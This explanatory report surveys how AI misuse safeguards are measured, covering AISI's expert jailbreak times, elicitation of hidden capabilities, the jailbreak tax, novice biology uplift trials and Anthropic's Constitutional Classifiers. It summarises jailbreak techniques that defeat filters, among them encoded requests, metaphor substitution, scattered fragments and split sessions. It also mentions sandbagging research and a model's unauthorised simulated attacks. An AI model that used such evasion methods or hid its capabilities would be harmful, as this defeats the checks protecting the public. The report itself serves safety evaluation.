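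An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to jailbreak. If the best-defended system takes five hours to jailbreak, that is an obstacle only if no model that takes 20 minutes can do the same job. AISI accepts this, but argues that safeguards on the leading systems can still delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes easy to use and widely available. For cyberattacks the delay may be short, since AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

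### Capability and resistance to attack

AISI tested whether more intelligent models are better at recognising and refusing disguised requests. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its resistance to attacks in a public competition. AISI ran the competition with Gray Swan, and participants tried to make AI agents misbehave in many different situations.

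Capability was only weakly related to resistance, accounting for about 10% of its variation in a linear fit (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies described more capable models doing slightly better, but nothing like the fortyfold difference in search time.

The data are success rates from a competition, not hours of expert work, and Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The weak trend may also reflect company resources rather than capability, because companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more work on safeguards.

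The comparison between domains is stronger evidence. Testers needed 10 minutes for one kind of harm and five hours for another on the same model, so its general capability can't explain the difference. AISI and Davies attribute most of the improvement to the effort companies put into filters, training and testing. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it, as Wei and colleagues predicted.

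### Newer models

AISI's later results are spread across system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's 2026 cards include more AISI results, but these tests cover cyberattacks instead of biology.

| System | Domain | Result | Was the fix retested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system in AISI's 2025 comparison | Biology | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes | Not stated |
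| Newer system in that comparison | Biology | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours | AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI retested; AISI expected similar jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber and biology | Four private organisations found none that qualified; no hours given | OpenAI retested older jailbreaks |

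The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 and the earlier seven-hour result cover different domains, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had become worse. Six hours for cyber requests may even be a considerable improvement, since one model in AISI's earlier tests took 10 minutes to break on requests outside biology.

According to OpenAI, AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration error, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside testers. The six hours therefore apply to an earlier version of the safeguards, and no comparable figure exists for the released version.

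AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in rounds. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. This is a better test than rechecking old attacks, because AISI could look for a way around each fix. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch. The jailbreaks also did not appear to weaken the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

OpenAI worries more about jailbreaks that work throughout a long task than about jailbreaks for individual requests, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If the task ends as soon as the safeguards block one turn, a jailbreak that gets through each turn 99% of the time completes 100 turns in about 37% of cases, while one that gets through 90% of the time does so in about 1 case in 38,000. Real attackers can often retry a blocked turn, so the difference would be smaller, but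 a jailbreak still has to be very reliable to be useful for a long task.

Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, and it says it retests each reported jailbreak after adding a fix. AISI still expected more red teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI also tested an attack from its own automated search on a hacking benchmark called CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely affected its skills. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections, it solved none. This retest is good evidence that OpenAI had stopped that particular attack, but the next attacker will probably use a different one.

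GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI used a fixed collection of techniques without inside information, while AISI's experts could adapt after each failed attempt and see which filter had caught it. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses between the two tests. But FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 for an automated search isn't a lower limit on what experts with this access would need to spend.

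OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations tested the safeguards with grey-box access and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. When it retried older cyber jailbreaks on an exploit-development benchmark, none led to a qualifying exploit.

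The card doesn't include the number of hours the four organisations worked, so their result is hard to interpret. Finding nothing in two days would be much weaker evidence than finding nothing in two months. The card's section on safeguards also mentions no jailbreak testing by AISI. AISI's September 2026 post about Astra covers a separate problem, unauthorised attacks that the model carried out in simulations. Astra may be the first system that AISI's testers couldn't jailbreak, or they may not have published an attempt.

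Later in September, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the safeguards it had used for the corresponding GPT-5.6 models rather than Astra's. The new models themselves refuse more reliably. Without filters, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% to 90.5% of prompts across five adversarial sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% to 59.0%. OpenAI had generated these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours the newer one, and it doesn't indicate how long an expert would need to jailbreak the new model.

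### What the hours measure

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. AISI gives a single time for each system, with no range, even though how long one search takes depends a lot on luck.

Suppose testers have the same small chance of success in every minute they work. Search times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If two systems are equally hard to break, the probability that the search on the second takes at least k times as long as the search on the first is

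1 / (1 + k).

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, and the probability for k = 42 is about 2%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the true ratio is very uncertain. On the same assumption, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Even if the two systems were equally hard to jailbreak, a tenfold gap like the one between developers would appear in one direction or the other about 18% of the time.

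Real search times probably vary less than this, since testers try familiar methods first. The difference in AISI's comparison is also more credible because a public attack worked on the older system, while the newer one required a new attack. But AISI chose this pair as an example of progress, and such examples tend to show a larger difference than a typical pair would. With so few trials, a system can also look more or less secure than it is.

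These times understate security because a typical attacker would need longer. The testers are experts, and with grey-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, they could see which layer stopped them and why. They also bring techniques from earlier models. OpenAI says its private testers don't start from scratch on each new model, and presumably AISI's don't either. A newcomer would need much longer, though an attacker with years of experience breaking models would have similar advantages.

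Reuse can also hide progress over time. If testers get better every year and still need the same number of hours, the safeguards must have improved. But reuse can make a system look more secure than it is when testers find nothing. Developers train and test their models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so a team that relies on the same methods is testing the model where its defences are probably strongest.

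The times also leave out account bans. OpenAI designed its biology safeguards on the assumption that an attacker needs help with many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would be a serious obstacle. OpenAI doesn't mention any bans on test accounts when it describes AISI's tests, and testers who lost access after their first suspicious prompts couldn't finish a test. The hours therefore understate the security of a service that closes accounts quickly, though they would be about right for one that rarely does.

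A small team's search time can also overstate security, because many people attack a popular model at once. Suppose an amateur would need 1,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with a constant chance of success per hour. If 1,000 amateurs searched independently at the same time, the first would succeed after about one hour on average. In practice they would take longer, because they would try many of the same things. Once one of them succeeds and shares the jailbreak, though, the others can use it too.

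AISI's focus on universal jailbreaks also overstates security, because an attacker with a single question doesn't need a universal jailbreak. The red-teaming hours for biology come from the domain where defences are strongest, so they don't represent the whole system.

Figures from different teams are even harder to compare. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, FAR.AI's summary of an event in December 2025, refers to universal jailbreaks within "a week of testing", which could mean anything from a few hours of work to well over a hundred. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. Anthropic added up the hours of everyone who red-teamed its Constitutional Classifiers. If 300 people each try for ten hours, the total is 3,000 hours, but nobody has worked on the problem for more than ten. Such a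 total would make a system look far more secure than the systems in AISI's figures, even if they were all equally hard for one expert to break.

The protection a long search provides also depends on how fast the developer reacts. Suppose an attacker searches around the clock and starts again whenever the developer blocks a jailbreak, which takes the developer a week each time. If the average search takes seven hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak about 96% of the time (168 hours out of every 175). If the developer takes only a day to block each jailbreak, this falls to 77%. If the search takes 700 hours and the developer still needs a week, it falls to 19%.

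## Capability evaluations and trials with human users

The hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model measure how hard it is to get harmful answers, but not how much those answers would help an attacker. A jailbroken model whose instructions are wrong is less dangerous than one whose instructions work. Capability evaluations test how much the model could help.

### Two tests that err in the same direction

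| | Safeguard red teaming | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How hard is it to get past the safeguards? | What could someone do with the model if nothing stopped them? |
| Safeguards | On | Usually off |
| Access | From an ordinary chat window to grey-box access | Often a version trained not to refuse, sometimes the weights |
| Typical effort | Minutes to weeks of expert work | Days for benchmarks, up to a couple of weeks for expert testing, months for human trials |
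| What too little effort misses | Jailbreaks | Capabilities |
| How the system then looks | Safer than it is | Safer than it is |

Developers can run the same benchmark for either purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes running cyber evaluations before the developer adds any safeguards, after it has added them, and as close to release as possible. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which version it tested. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the CyberGym hacking tasks with blocking off and few with it on.

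When both tests underestimate, the errors multiply. Suppose a determined attacker could get 80% of requests answered and 60% of the answers would be correct, so that 48% of requests would produce useful help. If each test measures only half the true rate, the testers get 40% and 30% and conclude that 12% of requests produce useful help, which is a quarter of the true figure.

Underestimating a capability can also mean that nobody tests the safeguards. Most leading developers have set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a person with basic training make a biological weapon, and they add stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. If a weak evaluation wrongly puts a model below the threshold, the developer may never build the filters that red-teamers would have attacked.

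The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to argue that a model is below a threshold. The developer can show that it scores lower than a model already judged safe, that it lacks a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, or that it doesn't help people who try to carry out a simulated attack. All three arguments rest on poor results, so their strength depends on how much effort went into getting better ones.

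Evaluations can also overestimate risk. A model that saw the test questions in training will score too high, and an evaluator with far more resources than any likely attacker will overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, given their resources and the other tools they could use.

### How evaluators draw out capability

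The simplest step is to remove the model's refusals. Many developers keep a "low-refusal" version of each model for testing, because safety training hides capabilities that even attackers with few resources can reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. Refusals can greatly lower a model's score. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to perform better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

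Better prompts and more computation also raise scores. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried ten ways of asking multiple-choice questions, from requesting an immediate answer to having the model reason first and then criticise its own reasoning. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it spend much more computation on each question.

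| Test | Immediate answer | Best of ten prompts | Best of ten prompts, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to misuse) | 87.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting, text only) | 62.5% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 55.6% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 56.1% | 85.9% | 92.4% |
| CloningScenarios (planning work with DNA) | 60.6% | 75.8% | 97.0% |

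An evaluator who asked for immediate answers would have come within three points of the best result on WMDP Bio but missed it by 36 points on CloningScenarios. The difference depends mostly on how much reasoning a question takes. Room to reason helps a model work through a cloning plan but does little to help it recall a fact. The gains are somewhat inflated because picking the best of ten prompts after seeing the results favors lucky runs. The CloningScenarios percentages fit a test of only 33 questions, so extra thinking may have produced just seven more correct answers.

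Attackers can also use more computation by running the model many times, but this helps only if they can tell which attempt worked. Someone attacking a computer can run each program the model writes and see whether it gets in, while a novice with twenty laboratory procedures can't tell which one is right. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores didn't improve. For professional-level hacking challenges, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

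A model's results also depend on the tools it is given. Evaluators testing hacking skills give the model direct access to a command line and standard attack software, and those testing biology often give it a web browser. Developers choose different tools and prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes their results hard to compare.

An evaluator then has to interpret the remaining failures. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance draws on elicitation guidelines from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It separates failures that a better prompt or tool would easily fix, limitations that some attackers could overcome in some situations, and real limits of the model. Only real limits are good evidence of safety. Techniques keep improving after a release, so the Forum suggests adding a margin to the result or treating it as valid for a limited time.

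### How large the gap can be

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed published examples of such techniques, including tool use, better prompting and choosing among several answers. It estimated how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. For most techniques the estimate was more than a fivefold increase, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

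Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now build several of the same methods into their models before release, so an outsider who adds them again may gain less.

A model might also hide a capability, which evaluators call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can recover hidden capabilities. They trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore full performance without it. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough, and it sometimes restored skills that the examples didn't cover. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, also worked in many cases but was less reliable. These results are reassuring where evaluators can write good examples, but less so for skills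 beyond those of any human expert, where evaluators might not be able to.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to look for the worst case before releasing it in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so testing only the version that refuses would have been of little use. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

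OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general benchmarks held up. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. They also had another OpenAI model insert mistakes into published laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They trained it for hacking on 264 competition challenges.

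In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and could use the browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. In hacking, the gains were within the margin of error. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't help, and browsing provided useful information in only 4% of cases. Without hints, the model solved none of the tasks on simulated networks. Three further methods each added no more than four percentage points.

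OpenAI compared the modified model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. *OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card (2025)* concluded that even this version did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

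This is a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, but it doesn't give a true upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and OpenAI was evaluating a product it wanted to release. On the other hand, the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in their comparison. The comparison therefore understates what attackers could already do without gpt-oss, and so overstates the risk its release added.

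Because of the difference between the two fields, evaluators can't correct for weak elicitation with a standard multiplier. Doubling every score would have been far too small a correction for the biology questions that the model refused, and far too large a one for hacking.

### Whether jailbreaking makes a model weaker

Most attackers who use a commercial service can't remove the refusals, so they need a jailbreak, and the jailbreak itself may make the answers worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one, the tax is

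1 − 60/80 = 25%.

To measure it, they use harmless questions with known answers and assume that harmful ones would suffer similarly.

In earlier work summarised by Zhu and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) applied eight attacks to versions of Llama 3.1 and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using questions in mathematics and biology. The jailbreak tax, which is the loss of accuracy caused by a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning to more than 90% for attacks in which another model rewrites the request. Given these results, a developer could reasonably have hoped that the most elaborate jailbreaks would produce mostly useless answers.

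Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on five newer Claude models. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced red-teamers to attack deployed safeguards, and took the best of their ten prompts for each combination. The table gives average accuracy across all the jailbreaks for the weakest model and for the strongest one at maximum thinking effort.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
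|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, whose accuracy fell by 7.1 points. About two thirds of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, and on the other four tests it lost an average of three points. Jailbroken Opus still did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak.

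Much of the difference comes from the 19 jailbreaks, out of 28, that encode the request. A weaker model often fails to decode the request and so answers the wrong question. The stronger models decode more of the encodings and have more capacity left for the problem. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced performance more, especially on questions that need a lot of reasoning.

An average over 28 jailbreaks also overstates how much accuracy the model loses when a good attacker jailbreaks it, because the attacker can choose a jailbreak that works and reduces accuracy only slightly. In Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search produces a string of text that makes the filters fail without changing the question. It reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. On a set of 25 harmful biology prompts, it got 92% to 100% past Anthropic's filters, depending on the model.

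The multiple-choice format makes the accuracy lost to jailbreaking look smaller than it is, because guessing alone scores 25% on GPQA. Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its raw accuracy but about 64% of its accuracy above chance. For Opus 4.6, the loss rises only from about 5.5% to 7.6%, so stronger models still lose less. The researchers also left the answer choices in plain language even when the question was encoded, a hint that a real attacker's questions wouldn't include.

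Jailbreaks may affect performance differently on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with individual reductions ranging from 2% to 76%. But the agent often failed to keep to the code it was supposed to use, so a real monitor might have caught it, and a more careful attacker might have lost less performance. OpenAI's automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's hacking performance, so jailbreaks don't necessarily reduce performance much on long tasks.

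Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Their evidence covers only Anthropic's models and five harmless biology tests, and most of the jailbreaks no longer get past current filters. The recommendation is still sound, because a developer who wants to claim that jailbreaks weaken its model can measure the effect for the particular model, attack and task. Anthropic would also benefit if the effect were large, so it had no obvious reason to find a small one.

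### Novices in a laboratory

A high benchmark score shows that a model can answer questions, but a person still has to ask the right ones and carry out the work. Trials with human users measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than with other available tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

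The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and work towards five goals that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

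The main measure was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was an estimated 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

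The trial was so imprecise because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those in the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher share of people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect but makes a very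 large one unlikely.

### What people add and lose

The trial recorded several problems that benchmarks don't measure. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that an expert might have noticed. The AI group requested its materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like.

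Many participants also used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine pictures. Using the models more didn't predict better results, and the group rated them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, which may not have been enough.

Tasks done on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 may be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies, because the largest gain on any one set was about fourfold. A ratio of odds that size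 would mean, for example, that if the internet group had got 20% right, the AI group would have got about 51% right, or 2.5 times as many.

On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI did better than experts who used only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and this limit may explain part of the difference. The models on their own often did better than the novices who used them, which means the novices were not getting the models' best performance. A trial with more skilled users would probably have found more uplift. Nearly 90% of participants said that safeguards gave them little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

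The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap. One trial tested physical laboratory work, and the other tested answers. Earlier trials loosely fit this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial in which novices' scores were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, and an Anthropic laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift. But Anthropic's laboratory trial had only eight participants, and a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 people and GPT-4 found at most mild uplift even though it involved no laboratory work.

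Laboratory trials can also overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, materials and clear goals, while a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy supplies without attracting attention. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get better at using the models, or recruit someone with experience.

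The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters don't explain the result. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. GPT-5 became available only six weeks into the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so participants did most of the work with models that developers have since replaced several times. A developer that cites the trial as evidence about a 2026 model would be assuming that none of the later improvements help a beginner in the lab.

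## Tests of filters and output monitoring

The best-protected commercial models run behind filters, unlike the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. The most detailed public evidence on these filters concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds the filters:

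1. The developers write a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without safety training writes requests in all of these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A model also writes new attacks.
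4. The developers fine-tune two language models on these examples and on a pool of ordinary harmless text. One becomes the input filter and the other the output filter.

The permitted categories are there to stop the filters from blocking everything that mentions chemistry. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

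The input filter should block prompts that ask the model to answer in a code, as well as harmful requests. The output filter receives only the answer and might not detect harmful content in it if it is encoded.

After the model writes each token t, the output filter estimates pₜ, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if pₜ passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears, which they couldn't if the filter had to wait for the end. In training, each estimate adds −ln(pₜ) to the filter's error if the full answer is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. For a harmful answer, an early estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3 and a later estimate of 0.9 adds 0.1, so the filter learns to raise its estimate as early as it can.

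### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

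None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on how "universal" is defined. Under FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, a jailbreak that produced eight of the ten answers would have counted.

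Some of the high scores probably exaggerate what the attackers obtained. The most successful participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got answers that matched the marking scheme only because they were very long. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report was caused by a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

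The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content and smaller filter models. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

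These results come from a different system than the one tested in the thousands of hours of red teaming, though the two are often quoted together. The human attackers tested the prototype, while the practical version covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against static attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

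### Why an answer is easier to judge than a prompt

An attacker can word a request in countless ways, and the input filter has to predict how the model will interpret each one. Useful answers vary less, because they have to contain the materials, quantities and steps that the attacker needs. For example, an attacker may hide a request for a recipe in a poem, but the answer is usually still recognizable as a recipe.

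In the 2025 tests, output filters did better than input filters on jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the model and the input filter.

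Output filters do worse when the answer is disguised. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that later red-teamers got past the 2025 design by having the model answer in substitute terms or metaphors, which look harmless to a filter that checks the output without the prompt. The red-teamers also got requests past the input filter by scattering the pieces through harmless text and having the model reassemble them. Two attacks that combined scattering with disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. That loss offers some protection, but Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose much less accuracy.

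Some answers are harmful only if the person who receives them misuses them. Anthropic notes in its rules for Fable 5 that an attack differs from a legitimate security test in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a filter can't determine from the text.

Attackers can also get past any filter that examines one exchange at a time, however accurate, by splitting a task across several sessions, as with Glukhov and colleagues' mosaic prompts.

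### The "++" version

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with disguised answers by using an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. A substitute term is much easier to recognise next to the instruction that introduced it. This first design used 50% more compute than the older pair of filters, so the researchers added a filter that needs less compute to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the model's activations.

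Red-teamers attacked each design with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk breach if it drew out answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
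| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, testers found one high-risk breach in the final version, and it took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got all eight answers from this version, while four had done so against the older pair of filters, after an average of 27 hours each.

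The saving in computation is large and easy to verify, but the gain in security is less certain because breaches were rare. If the final version were as easy to breach per query as the older pair, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.7 breaches, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in favour of the newer designs slightly less than 5% of the time. The questions, the rewards and the model behind the filters also changed between tests.

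Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came before the new design. The final version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, which is reasonable given such a large saving.

Bug-bounty participants are also not the strongest attackers. None of them found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions against the two-classifier design, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The bug bounty's clean result for the final version is therefore weak evidence that it would resist such experts.

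### Reading activations and written reasoning

While the model produces an answer, the service has already computed its activations, so a probe can reuse them almost for free. At each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A high zₜ means that the exchange looks harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

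A probe that must act during an answer is hard to train, because the label applies to the whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one go on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. A low score on the harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the answer later becomes dangerous, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

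On about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Using both together worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate filters. In the deployed design, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the classifier can reverse the probe's result. For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm.

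The stored attacks were static, and nobody had designed them to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate filters did.

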